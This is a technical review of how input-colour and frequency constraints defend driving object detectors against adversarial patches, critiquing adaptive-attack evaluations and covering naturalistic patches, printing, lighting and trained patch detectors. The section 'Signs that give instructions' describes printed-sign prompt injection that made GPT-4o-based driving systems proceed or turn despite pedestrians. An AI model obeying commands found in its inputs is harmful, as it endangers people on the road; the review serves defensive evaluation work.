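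The paper describes the greyscale patch as bypassing the constraints, but the published results don't show whether it does so completely, because the paper counts altered pixels only for unmodified patches. The repairs may still be removing part of the greyscale patch, in which case a more careful attacker could do more damage. If the repairs hardly touch it, the higher score comes entirely from what the attacker had to give up, such as colour. Running the same patch on the undefended detector would help settle this, since a score near 38% would mean that the patch passes through the constraints intact.

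### What each rule adds

Feng and colleagues repeated the attacks with fewer rules active and adjusted the patches to match the remaining rules. For instance, they did not restrict a patch's colours when neither colour rule was active. Each cell gives mAP, followed by hallucinations per image.

| Active rules | Unmodified | Greyscale, in parts | Permitted colours | Lowest mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
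| Frequency | 33.67%, 1.8 | 31.33%, 2.5 | 18.33%, 5.9 | 18.33% |
| Frequency, hue and saturation | 44.33%, 0.97 | 36.67%, 3.0 | 44.67%, 1.0 | 36.67% |
| All three | 44.33%, 0.89 | 38.00%, 3.3 | 43.33%, 1.3 | 38.00% |

The column headings are slightly misleading for the first row, where only the frequency rule was active. Both adapted patches in that row were in full colour and differed mainly in how much of their area the attacker could use.

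The frequency rule alone gives no worst-case gain in mAP. It raises mAP against an unmodified patch, but the whole gain disappears once the attacker breaks up the patch. It does slightly reduce worst-case hallucinations, from 7.2 to 5.9 per image. This rule altered more patch pixels than either of the others, so the pixel counts given earlier are a poor guide to how well a rule protects the detector.

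Adding the hue and saturation rule doubles the worst-case score, from 18.33% to 36.67%, probably because it forces the attacker to give up vivid colour. In greyscale, each pixel has one adjustable value instead of three, and the patch can no longer imitate the colours of a real object such as a traffic light.

The paper doesn't test the hue and saturation rule alone, so it is unclear whether the frequency rule contributes to this result. The missing test would use an unbroken greyscale patch, which satisfies the hue and saturation rule. If mAP fell well below 36.67%, the frequency rule would be helping by forcing the attacker to break up the patch. If mAP stayed about the same, a carmaker could drop the frequency rule and with it the need for a depth map. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than the strongest defence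 in it. Feng and colleagues hope that constraints will be an exception, but these results can't confirm it.

The evidence for the rare-colour rule is weaker still. According to the paper's text, the rule improves on the other two, but according to the caption of its results table, it slightly decreases performance. Each claim has some support, because adding the rule raises mAP by 1.33 points under the greyscale attack and lowers it by the same amount under the permitted-colour attack. Hallucinations rise slightly under both. The gain under the greyscale attack is particularly hard to credit to the rule's effect on the patch, since the rule should leave most of a grey patch unchanged. The gain may be due to chance, or to the rule changing thousands of natural pixels.

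### A sign that the search was too weak

Each adaptive result depends on how well the attack software searched. One way to check the search is to compare two attackers, A and B, where B can use every patch that A can. B's best patch must then be at least as harmful as A's. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for noise attacks, where a larger permitted change should always lead to more successful attacks.

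The two adapted attacks fail this check. The permitted colours almost certainly include the ordinary greys, so the attacker limited to permitted colours could have chosen the greyscale patch. That attacker should have lowered mAP to 38.00% or less, but the search stopped at 43.33%. With only the frequency rule and the hue and saturation rule active, the gap is wider, at 44.67% for the adapted patch against 36.67% for the greyscale one. In that setting, mAP was no lower with the adapted patch than with no patch, and slightly higher than with the unmodified patch.

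The permitted-colour attack therefore missed patches that were far more harmful than the ones it found. Its score of 43.33% is almost no evidence of how well the constraints hold up against coloured patches. These may be the most important case, since a muted patch can still use three colour channels. Feng and colleagues note that the attack did worse than the greyscale one and suggest that attacking the colour rules needs more thought.

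The greyscale result may also be too favourable. No attack can rule out a more harmful patch, so 38.00% is an upper limit on the true worst-case score. Measured from the undefended score of 19.33%, the 74% recovery is also an upper limit in this setting, apart from sampling error. A stronger attack on the undefended detector would lower that starting score and change the percentage.

### Added objects rather than hidden ones

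The 2022 attack mostly added false objects, and it raised the undefended detector's disappearance rate only from 43.72% to 44.89%. With all three constraints, the true positive rate was 52.06% on clean images and higher under each of the three attacks: 53.39% for the unmodified patch, 52.74% for greyscale and 52.71% for permitted colours.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the constraints may clean up some noise in the natural scene. Alternatively, a few phantom boxes may have landed by chance on real objects that the detector had otherwise missed. Either could explain differences this small, and neither suggests that the patches hid anything.

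Hiding attacks need a separate test, because hiding a pedestrian may require different patterns from creating a phantom. Colour might matter less, for example, if the patch only has to disrupt the outline of a body. The low-contrast patches that seriously weakened the wavelet defence were hiding patches.

A hiding patch usually sits on the object it is meant to hide, so blacking out the patch would also cover part of the object. The 2022 images used a free-standing panel instead.

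### How hard the attacker tried

Feng and colleagues ran every attack for 100 optimisation steps. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps is not meaningful, since computing time is cheap. Carlini and colleagues similarly see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Still, 100 steps can be enough for some attacks. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 in their own, depending on when the search stopped improving. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper doesn't show whether its search had stopped improving by step 100, and the nesting check suggests that at least one attack missed a stronger patch it could have found.

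Armory's later baselines for the CARLA simulator ran Robust DPatch for 2,000 steps. These baselines use different sets of 15 to 31 images, so their scores are not comparable with the 2022 scores. The longer attack lowered mAP by only 7 points on Armory's street-level test set, while the 2022 attack lowered it by 25 points on its own images.

The attacks also used different step sizes, 0.05 in the 2022 attack and 0.002 in Armory's. If both are on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), each attack had enough steps to move a pixel across the whole range several times, but the 2022 attack's steps were 25 times as large, which makes fine adjustment harder.

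A comparison within Armory's baselines is more informative because it runs two attacks on the same images. The second, Adversarial Patch, used only 1,000 steps. The figures are for an undefended, camera-only detector, with 20 images in each set.

| Images | Attack | mAP | Disappearance rate | Hallucinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street test set | None | 0.79 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| Street test set | Robust DPatch | 0.72 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
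| Street test set | Adversarial Patch | 0.38 | 0.40 | 42.6 |
| Overhead development set | None | 0.65 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| Overhead development set | Robust DPatch | 0.43 | 0.40 | 16.9 |
| Overhead development set | Adversarial Patch | 0.05 | 0.80 | 56.1 |

Adversarial Patch did far more damage than Robust DPatch with half the steps, so the choice of attack can matter more than the length of the search. All three attacks in the 2022 paper are versions of Robust DPatch, the weaker attack here, and nobody appears to have published a test of the 2022 constraints against an adapted version of Adversarial Patch. Adversarial Patch also made many more objects disappear, so the same simulator could be used to test patches that both add and hide objects.

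Armory lists no results for JPEG compression against Adversarial Patch, the strongest attack, on the camera-only detector. Its JPEG defence is not fully differentiable, so the attack software cannot compute gradients through it. Rules that black out pixels create the same obstacle. The 2022 attacks largely avoid it by keeping the patch within the rules, which is sensible provided the search for a patch still works well under those limits.

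Armory's tests of detectors that use both colour and depth also let the attacker change the depth readings, by up to 3 metres in most runs. Adversarial Patch then lowered mAP on the street test set from 0.90 to 0.50. The frequency rule depends on the depth map, but Feng and colleagues do not describe any attack on it.

Their experiments cover only one detector, so it is unclear whether a single-pass detector such as YOLO would benefit as much. They acknowledge that better adaptive attacks may exist, for example ones with more steps. Their 2024 revision adds a new attack.

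### Combining results across attacks

Reporting each attack's average separately can make a defence look stronger than it is. Let $s(a,x)$ equal 1 if the defence holds against attack $a$ in scene $x$, and 0 if it fails. For $n$ scenes,

$$\frac1n\sum_x \min_a s(a,x)\ \le\ \min_a \frac1n\sum_x s(a,x)$$

The right side is the average for the single most successful attack. The left side uses the most successful attack for each scene, and Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting it.

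Suppose that, out of ten scenes, a greyscale patch creates a phantom in scenes 1 to 4 and a coloured patch does so in scenes 4 to 6. The defence holds in 70% of scenes against the coloured patch and 60% against the greyscale one, which is its worst result against a single patch. But an attacker who picks the better patch for each scene succeeds in six of them, so the defence holds in only 40%. A roadside attacker can make that choice because they know the location before putting up the patch. Feng and colleagues report only separate averages for each attack, and their lowest mAP for each set of rules comes from a single attack.

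### A checklist for judging an evaluation

The following questions adapt the advice of Carlini and colleagues to input constraints. The researchers warn that no list can guarantee a sound evaluation, and that a useless defence could satisfy every item on theirs.

1. **What exactly is the claim?** It should state the attacker's goal, the largest patch allowed, where the patch may be and whether the attacker can affect the depth map.
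2. **Did someone design the attack for these particular rules?** The attacker should know every threshold and the order of the repairs. It is a good sign if people outside the project took part.
3. **Do the adapted patches actually satisfy the rules?** A count of the pixels that the repairs still alter answers this directly. If the count is high, the test hasn't yet reached the patches that matter most.
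4. **Do the attacks rank sensibly?** Adapted patches should do more damage than unmodified ones, and an attacker with more freedom should never do worse.
5. **Had the search finished?** Doubling the number of steps should make no real difference to the result. Starting from several random patches helps show that the search did not simply get stuck.
6. **Does a method that needs no gradients do better?** Some attacks only try changes and observe the detector's output. They should usually lose to an attack that calculates the effect of each pixel. If they win, the defence is probably obstructing the calculation.
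7. **Does damage grow with patch size?** A patch that covers almost the whole image should defeat any detector. If it doesn't, the attack software is faulty.
8. **Are there separate results for hiding and appearing attacks?** Each needs patches optimised for that goal, and the disappearance rate should stand beside mAP and hallucinations.
9. **What happens when each rule is removed in turn?** This requires a new attack for every combination, including each rule alone. Otherwise an unnecessary rule can take credit for the work of another.
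10. **Can others repeat the test?** They need the code, the detector's weights and all the attack settings. Any later change to a threshold or repair calls for a new adaptive attack, because the old patches fit the old rules.

A carmaker should also include patches that resemble ordinary pictures, since they may satisfy the constraints without any special effort by the attacker.

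## Patches that resemble ordinary scene content, and the effect of light and printing

Input constraints rest on the assumption that a harmful patch looks statistically unusual. Feng and colleagues observe that patches in existing attacks "tend to exhibit anomalous characteristics". A patch that fools the detector and satisfies every constraint gets through unchanged. The greyscale patches in the previous section came close to doing this because they had no colour. Other patches may do it because they look like ordinary pictures, or because printing and light have dulled them before the camera captures them.

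### How attackers make natural-looking patches

A naturalistic patch looks like an ordinary picture, such as a dog on a T-shirt. Instead of adjusting pixels freely, the attacker adjusts the input of an image generator, a model that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture $G(z)$. In outline, the attacker solves

$$z^*=\underset{z}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big(f(A(x,G(z),t))\big)\Big]$$

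The function $A$ pastes the picture into a scene $x$ with a random change $t$ in size or angle. The detector is $f$, and $L$ is its confidence in the object that the attacker wants to hide. The software calculates how each number in $z$ affects that confidence and adjusts the numbers to lower it. The generator produces every candidate, so each one stays close to a natural picture.

A natural picture satisfies many constraints at once, including ones that nobody has written yet. A picture of a brown dog has few hues and mostly common colours, so it would probably pass both colour constraints. The fur might have enough fine detail to break the frequency constraint, but only if the picture also reached the minimum area. The attacker has a much smaller search space, however, because the generator can't produce most of the patterns that are possible when pixels are chosen freely.

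### The 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is the broadest test of patch defences so far, covering 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The researchers computed 94 patches, using full access to the detector each was meant to fool, and pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, making 94,000 images. Most of the patches hide people. The photographs come from two general collections, not from driving data.

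Without a defence, the average precision for people was 92.7% on clean images, compared with the 30.7% under attack reported earlier. Three defences raised the score under attack to about 76%:

- **NutNet** uses a network that has learned to reconstruct clean images, and masks whatever it reconstructs badly.
- **PAD** looks for areas that share little information with their surroundings and that compress differently. It takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car.
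- **NAPGuard** is a detector trained to find patches, including naturalistic ones.

Local gradients smoothing, the tested method most like the frequency constraint, came fourth. According to the benchmark's supplement, it also lowered the score on clean images by 6 points, to 86.6%, while NAPGuard lowered it by almost nothing. In a small test of an appearing attack, local gradients smoothing cut the average precision of phantom people from 35.4% to 3.1% on one detector and from 10.6% to 0.8% on Faster R-CNN. That attack was not adapted to the defence.

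The table gives average precision for people, in percent, under two ordinary patches and two pictures of dogs. The SAC defence uses a trained model to outline and remove patches.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (ordinary) | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| T-SEA (ordinary) | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| GNAP (dog) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
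| DM-NAP (dog) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

Zheng and colleagues point out that most defences barely improve the score under the naturalistic patches. But these patches lower the undefended detectors' scores by only about 20 points, while AdvPatch lowers them by nearly 60. Even with a defence in place, ordinary patches usually leave a lower score than naturalistic ones. An attacker who wants to do the most damage in this benchmark would therefore still choose an ordinary patch, unless a person might notice it and take it down.

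The share of the damage that each defence repairs is a fairer comparison. SAC repairs about 31% of the loss from AdvPatch and almost none of the loss from the two dog patches. PAD repairs about 59% of the loss from AdvPatch, and about 50% and 62% of the loss from the dog patches. Some defences therefore do miss naturalistic patches, but PAD handles them about as well as ordinary ones. These percentages are rough because the scores for individual attacks don't fit the overall average of 30.7% and may come from a different selection of detectors.

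### Why some defences miss naturalistic patches

Earlier researchers had suggested that naturalistic patches escape because their fine detail blends in with the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of the patches and found little difference between naturalistic and ordinary ones. They then compared the patches with clean images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how different two sets of images are:

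$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

A neural network first converts every image into a list of features. The vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets, the matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary together, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the averages and the variation match. The ordinary patches all had similar distances from clean images, but the naturalistic patches had quite different ones. The researchers conclude that naturalistic patches are hard to stop because of their data distribution, not their high frequencies.

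The retraining results support this explanation. Retraining NAPGuard on the benchmark's more varied patches raised its score against the DM-NAP dog from 71.4% to 85.7%. Across the three retrained defences, the average gain was 15 points. Zheng and colleagues also report an exception, a set of patches that did not look natural but still had an unusual distance and got past NAPGuard. These were made with an attack called TC-EGA against the YOLOv2 detector. Patches therefore seem to get past a defence because they are unfamiliar to it, and looking natural is only one way to be unfamiliar.

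This is partly good news for hand-made rules, which don't learn from example patches and so can't fail merely because a new patch is unlike the old ones. PAD isn't trained on patches either, which may be why it handled the dog patches so well. However, PAD compares each area with its surroundings, whereas the 2022 constraints use fixed thresholds that Feng and colleagues chose partly from data. If all the patches in that data were noisy and colourful, the thresholds could miss patches that look different, just as a model trained on the same data could.

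The frequency result is harder to interpret. If naturalistic patches contain as much fine detail as ordinary ones, a frequency rule should flag both about equally often. But Zheng and colleagues also say that this detail is hard to distinguish from the background's, so a threshold strict enough to catch a picture of fur might also catch hedges and gravel. The benchmark did not include the 2022 constraints, so it doesn't show how often either would happen.

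### Properties that an attack cannot give up

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences. Jedi, which identifies patches by their high entropy, and Zmask, which identifies them by unusually strong responses inside the detector, were exceptions because suppressing either property makes a patch less harmful. The researchers consider both properties universal to patches.

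This suggests testing any proposed rule by asking how much harm a patch can still do without the forbidden property. A rule against fine detail does badly on this test, since attackers can smooth a patch with little loss of effect. A rule against vivid colour does somewhat better, because the greyscale patch in the 2022 experiments did less damage than the unrestricted patch did to the undefended detector, though it was still harmful.

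Two things weaken the evidence that universal properties remain reliable under adaptive attack. For both Jedi and Zmask, the benchmark reused adaptive attacks from the papers that introduced those defences, and a defence's own developers may not find its worst weakness. Jedi also scored fairly low against ordinary patches, so its score had less room to fall.

Jedi did much worse in a physical test later in 2025. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed a computed pattern on a shirt and trousers. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96% of video frames, and in at least 65% when the same detector used any one of nine defences. Three of the nine resemble input constraints because they flag steep changes in brightness or high entropy before the detector runs. Of these three, the attack succeeded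 in 83% of frames against local gradients smoothing, 70% against IDBD and 88% against Jedi.

The researchers did not try to make the clothes look natural, so this is not evidence about naturalistic patches. It does show that a pattern can defeat a defence it was not designed to defeat, because the researchers computed the pattern without using any of these three defences. Blacking out the pattern also does more harm with clothing than with a small patch, because a rule that worked perfectly would turn most of the pedestrian black.

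### What a printer does to a patch

A printed patch reaches the detector only after the printer, the light and the camera have all changed it. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) noted that printers can produce only a limited range of colours and may not reproduce even those faithfully. Attackers prepare for this with two penalties, which *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses in roughly this form for a patch with $N$ pixels:

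$$L_{\text{TV}}=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{h_{i,j}^2+v_{i,j}^2},\qquad L_{\text{NPS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\min_{c}\,\lvert p_{i,j}-c\rvert$$

Here $p_{i,j}$ is a pixel of the patch, $h_{i,j}$ and $v_{i,j}$ are its differences from the next pixel across and the next pixel down, and $c$ runs over a list of printable colours. The total variation penalty $L_{\text{TV}}$ is the smoothing penalty mentioned earlier, and the non-printability score $L_{\text{NPS}}$ grows when a colour is far from any printable colour. Minimising $L_{\text{TV}}$ reduces the fine detail that a frequency constraint responds to, and minimising $L_{\text{NPS}}$ often removes the most extreme colours, which are the most likely to be rare in street scenes. An attacker who only wants a patch to print well may therefore move it towards the permitted range without knowing the defence exists.

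The printer then moves it further. *DOEPatch* (2023) compared a digital patch with a photograph of the same patch on a cotton T-shirt, and the smoothness penalty was lower for the photograph, meaning that the pattern had become smoother. Two invented examples show how this could affect the 2022 constraints:

- **Fine detail.** A black-and-white checkerboard with squares two pixels wide has a score of about 600 in the frequency constraint, twice the threshold. If the photographed print ranges only from 60 to 180 instead of 0 to 255, the score drops to about 280, and the constraint no longer applies.
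- **Rare colours.** The magenta (250, 20, 235) from the earlier example might print as (190, 50, 170). This falls into the duller colour cube that the example assumed was permitted, so the printer has already made much the same change that the rare-colour constraint would have made.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) photographed digital patches and their printed versions with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera, and found that 99.34% of pixels differed on average. This figure counts even the slightest difference, so it is a poor measure of how well printed patches still fool the detector. The paper concludes that attackers need to optimise patches in the physical world, because success on a screen does not carry over reliably.

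In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure which colours one printer could produce. They then computed two kinds of patch for aerial images with identical settings, one limited to the measured colours and the other to an evenly spaced set of digital colours. The printable patch was more effective against three of six models that label every pixel of an image. The digital patch was more effective against two of four object detectors, but neither patch raised the success rate on any detector by more than 2.6 points over a control of the same size.

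In their follow-up experiments, the number of inks, from 3 to 32, had no consistent effect on the attack. Palettes that differed in hue but had the same number of inks, lightness and colourfulness had net success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. The hue and saturation constraint needs at least 11 filled hue bins in a small window, and a patch printed in three inks would rarely fill that many. If the result also holds for driving detectors, limiting the number of hues would hinder the attacker very little, and the choice of hues would matter more. The rare-colour constraint limits that choice but leaves 1,362 colour cubes available.

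Shrestha and colleagues also tested printed decals and detected no transfer of the attack. However, their data are consistent with a physical success rate of up to 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%, so the test could not distinguish no transfer from full transfer.

### Distance and viewing angle

Distance removes fine detail because each camera pixel covers a larger area of the patch. Shrestha and colleagues express this as

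$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of printed dots across the patch, $s$ is its width in metres, $g$ is the width of the scene covered by one camera pixel, and $\rho$ is the number of dots that fall within that pixel. With the 800-pixel-wide image and 90° field of view assumed earlier, one pixel covers 2.5 cm at 10 metres. A patch one metre wide with 300 dots across then has 7.5 dots per pixel in each direction, and the camera records only their average.

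A frequency constraint can flag a pattern at one distance and miss it at another. An example would be a black-and-white checkerboard of 5 cm squares on a banner three metres square.

| Distance | Width of a square in the image | Approximate frequency score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 pixels | 260, just below the threshold |
| 10 m | 2 pixels | 600 |
| 20 m | 1 pixel | up to 1,530, depending on alignment |
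| 40 m | half a pixel | close to 0, because the squares blend into grey |

An attacker could use larger shapes that stay below the threshold at every distance where the patch needs to work. These shapes would also survive the camera's averaging, so designing a patch to work at long range also helps it pass the frequency constraint.

The viewing angle limits attacks too. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reconstructed real places in three dimensions, including 28 scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, attached a patch to a surface in each, and rendered the scene from many positions. The set of positions from which an attack works, which they call its operational envelope, was often narrow, even when the patch worked from the view it was designed for. The reconstructions agreed with matched physical photographs in 99.3% of cases, compared with 93.5% for the common method of pasting a transformed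 patch into a flat image. For close, oblique views, flat pasting could predict high success for patches that almost never worked physically.

Yuan and Zhang also found that the penalties for roughness and unprintable colours mainly affected how smooth and printable a patch was. Accounting for realistic viewing geometry did more to widen the range of conditions in which the patch worked. This is further evidence that an attacker can make a patch smoother without making it much less effective.

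### Coloured light, glare and camera processing

Researchers often simulate a change of light by shifting every hue in an image. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) compared this with shining a coloured lamp on a real scene. They used a printed patch meant to suppress all detections by YOLOv3 and trained a small network to find the digital settings that best matched the lamp. In one matched pair of images, the detector's mAP was 0.14 with the digital change but 0.40 with the real lamp, so the patch was much less effective under the lamp. The patch did not work at lamp hues between about 200° and 300° (blue to violet).

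A colour shift and a coloured lamp change the appearance of ink differently. Suppose a red ink appears as (220, 40, 60) in white light. Shifting its hue by 240° gives (40, 60, 220), an equally vivid blue. A blue lamp, however, provides little red light for the ink to reflect. If the lamp scales the red, green and blue channels by 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the ink appears as (44, 12, 60), a very dark violet. Contrast between inks can disappear in the same way, and the remaining hues become more similar, which makes the hue and saturation constraint less likely to flag the patch.

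Glare has a similar effect on saturation. If haze or a reflection adds 50 levels to every channel, a pixel of (120, 80, 90) becomes (170, 130, 140). Its hue does not change, but its saturation on a scale of 0 to 255 falls from 85 to 60, below the constraint's limit of 64. In very strong light, the camera records the brightest areas as plain white. Schack and colleagues found that their printed patch then had no effect, while dimmer light made little difference. A patch washed out in this way passes the constraints but is harmless.

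Schack and colleagues caution that they used one indoor scene, ordinary paper and a few household objects. They also did not test a defence. The brightness result agrees in direction with the benchmark's physical tests, in which Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at five light levels. As the light increased, attacks became weaker and defences worked better. PAD did worse on these photographs than in the digital tests because it often mistook people for patches.

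Camera processing adds more variation. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work showing that differences between cameras can strongly affect whether an attack remains stable. Noise reduction smooths a patch, which could bring it under a constraint's threshold, but many cameras also sharpen edges and boost colours, which could push a borderline patch back over it.

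Light and printing are still not a dependable defence. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept high success rates after being printed and photographed. Measuring how printing affects an input constraint would require running the constraint and the undefended detector on the same photographs of printed patches. The dangerous patches are those that the constraint leaves alone and that still fool the detector. Feng and colleagues inserted their patches with software, so their results don't show how common such patches would be.

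### Signs that give instructions

Some driving systems under development use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Such a model can treat the text on a sign as an instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *CHAI* with printed signs carrying short commands. Their software searched for effective wording, then for colours and placement that made the model more likely to follow the command.

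The researchers tested DriveLM, a system that reasons about a driving scene through a series of questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model. On images not used to design the signs, the attack produced the attacker's chosen action in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. In one case, the system chose to turn left although pedestrians were crossing. They also put printed signs in front of a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another robot. With a sign on the other robot, GPT-4o told the vehicle to proceed in 88% of cases, up from 4% without one. The rate for a second model, InternVL, rose from 17% to 54%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

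In one of these tests, GPT-4o identified a risk of collision if the vehicle moved forward, but still followed a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD". The model had read the sign correctly, and the sign contained no hidden pattern. Colours helped but weren't essential. Signs with effective wording and a plain design, such as black on white, still made DriveLM proceed in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for the full method.

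A black-and-white sign with written instructions satisfies both colour constraints, and large, plain letters need not contain much fine detail. A stricter threshold would not help, because the constraints measure only colour and texture, and the harm comes from what the words mean. An ordinary object detector does not follow written instructions, so this attack is outside the threat Feng and colleagues set out to address. But a carmaker that adds a vision-language model to its system can't expect input constraints to stop the attack.

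Removing all text from the image would stop these signs from working, but it would also remove text that the car needs to read. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. They argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given what else is happening on the road.

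## Combining constraints with other defences in a vehicle

A greyscale patch or a natural-looking picture can satisfy both colour constraints, so a carmaker that uses constraints also needs a defence against the patches they let through. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing*, the retitled December 2024 revision of Feng and colleagues' paper, combines colour rules with a trained model that finds patches. Feng lists the revision as a preprint.

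### Oracles and smoothers

The revision describes patch removal as two parts, in a framework called OODSmoother. An oracle scores each pixel by how far out of distribution it looks, meaning how unlike a natural image. A smoother then repairs the image according to the scores. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, from 0 for natural to 1 for patch, and $r_i$ is a replacement colour, a simple smoother would be

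$$f(z)_i=(1-s_i)\,z_i+s_i\,r_i$$

The 2022 constraints fit this description. In the hue and saturation constraint, the oracle scores 1 for any pixel whose window breaks the limits, and the replacement colour is black. In the rare-colour constraint, the replacement is the nearest permitted colour. *PatchZero* uses a trained model as the oracle and repaints the patch with the mean pixel value, which usually stands out less than black.

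Separating scoring from repair helps to explain why a defence failed. If a patch was missed because its scores were low, a better repair won't help. If the scores were right but the detector still missed the pedestrian, the repair is the problem. The pixel counts in the 2022 paper measure only the oracles, while mAP measures the oracle, the smoother and the detector together.

The revision also reports an adaptive attack that breaks defences with trained oracles. With patches of 100×100 pixels, the attack lowers mAP from 53.6% to 6.2% for Segment and Complete (SAC) on COCO, and from 68.9% to 7.0% for PatchZero on Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs. If an attacker can keep the oracle's scores low, the smoother leaves the patch in the image.

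Feng and colleagues propose colour-based oracles called SemPrior. In the revision's abstract, they claim a gain of up to 40% for SemPrior alone and up to 60% in combination with an existing defence. The abstract does not specify whether these are percentage points or which data they come from.

The larger figure, 60%, is either a relative gain or comes from a different comparison, and it would be a mistake to read it as 60 points of mAP on COCO under the new attack. Adding 60 points to SAC's 6.2% under that attack would give 66.2%, well above its 53.6% before the attack, and adding them to PatchZero's 7.0% would give 67.0%, almost a complete recovery. If the gain is relative, SAC would improve from 6.2% to only 9.9%, which would be of little use in a car.

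### How Segment and Complete works

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) finds the patch with a small neural network, called a segmenter, that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. The defence marks every pixel with a probability above 0.5, tries to complete the marked area into a full square, and blacks out the result. The detector needs no retraining.

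The segmenter first trains on 55,000 images containing patches computed to fool the detector, then on patches computed to fool the segmenter itself, a step called self adversarial training. The second stage needs no labels for the objects in the scene, only the location of the patch, which the software sets. It doesn't involve the detector either, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors.

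The completion step handles a segmenter that finds only part of the patch. It uses the Hamming distance, which here is the number of pixels on which two masks disagree. For a patch known to be $s$ pixels wide, the software considers every $s\times s$ square in the image and keeps those that satisfy

$$\frac{d_H(\hat M, M')}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

where $\hat M$ is the segmenter's mask, $M'$ is the candidate square, and $\gamma$ is the permitted share of disagreement. It then blacks out all the squares it kept. If the true patch is within the permitted distance, it is one of those squares, so the final mask is guaranteed to cover it completely.

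Suppose the patch is 100×100 pixels, and the segmenter marks 8,000 of its 10,000 pixels and another 500 outside it. The masks disagree on 2,000 + 500 = 2,500 pixels, or 0.25 of the patch's area. With $\gamma=0.3$, the defence removes the whole patch, including the 2,000 pixels the segmenter missed.

The guarantee requires removing some of the scene around the patch. Even if the segmenter finds this patch perfectly, a square shifted sideways by 15 pixels differs from the mask by 3,000 pixels, exactly the permitted share. That square could also be the real patch, so the software has to remove it too. In total, it removes about 16,400 pixels, 64% more than the patch covers. SAC therefore starts with a low $\gamma$ and raises it only if no square qualifies.

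Completion cannot help if the attacker makes the segmenter return an empty mask. An empty mask disagrees with the true patch on all of the patch's pixels, a share of 1, and it disagrees just as much with every other square of that size, so completion cannot tell which square is the patch. The guarantee also covers only the patch sizes on a list, which for COCO runs from 25 to 125 pixels in steps of 25. With the 800-pixel-wide image and 90° field of view assumed earlier, a 25-pixel square is 1.25 metres wide at 20 metres, so a vehicle team would have to add smaller sizes to cover a sheet of paper at that distance.

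For patches of unknown shape, SAC combines the segmenter's original mask with the completed one, so it can remove an irregular patch even if no square fits it.

In its original tests on COCO, SAC left the clean mAP at 49.0% and scored 45.0% under attack with 100×100 patches. That was 30.6 points better than the undefended detector, so SAC recovered about 88% of the mAP lost to the attack. The clean score in the 2024 revision is higher, at 53.6%, so the two papers must have used different settings, and their figures are not directly comparable.

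Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on photographs of printed patches from APRICOT, after outlining each patch to the pixel by hand or with software. It reduced the rate of successful targeted attacks from 7.97% to 2.17%. Because the rate was already low without SAC, this is only modest evidence about strong physical attacks.

### Where a colour rule can help a trained model

Liu and colleagues argue that a trained segmenter is more powerful than predefined criteria, such as the steep gradients used by local gradients smoothing. A trained model can combine many weak signs of a patch, including signs that nobody has described. It also works on muted patches if similar ones were in its training data.

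*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* raises objections that apply to SAC.

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) argues that defences trained on ready-made patches may do badly on unfamiliar ones, and that most focus on hiding attacks and have not been shown to stop appearing attacks. It adds that the patch-finding model may itself be open to attack because it is also a neural network. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SAC recovered only about 31% of the loss from AdvPatch, which supports the point about unfamiliar patches.

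A fixed colour rule is harder to evade in this way. Small, coordinated changes to many pixels can greatly change a neural network's output, and the attacker's software can calculate which changes to make. The hue and saturation constraint depends only on the number of hues and the mean saturation. A patch with 13 hue bins and a mean saturation of 180 breaks the rule whatever its pattern, and can pass only if its colours become fewer or duller.

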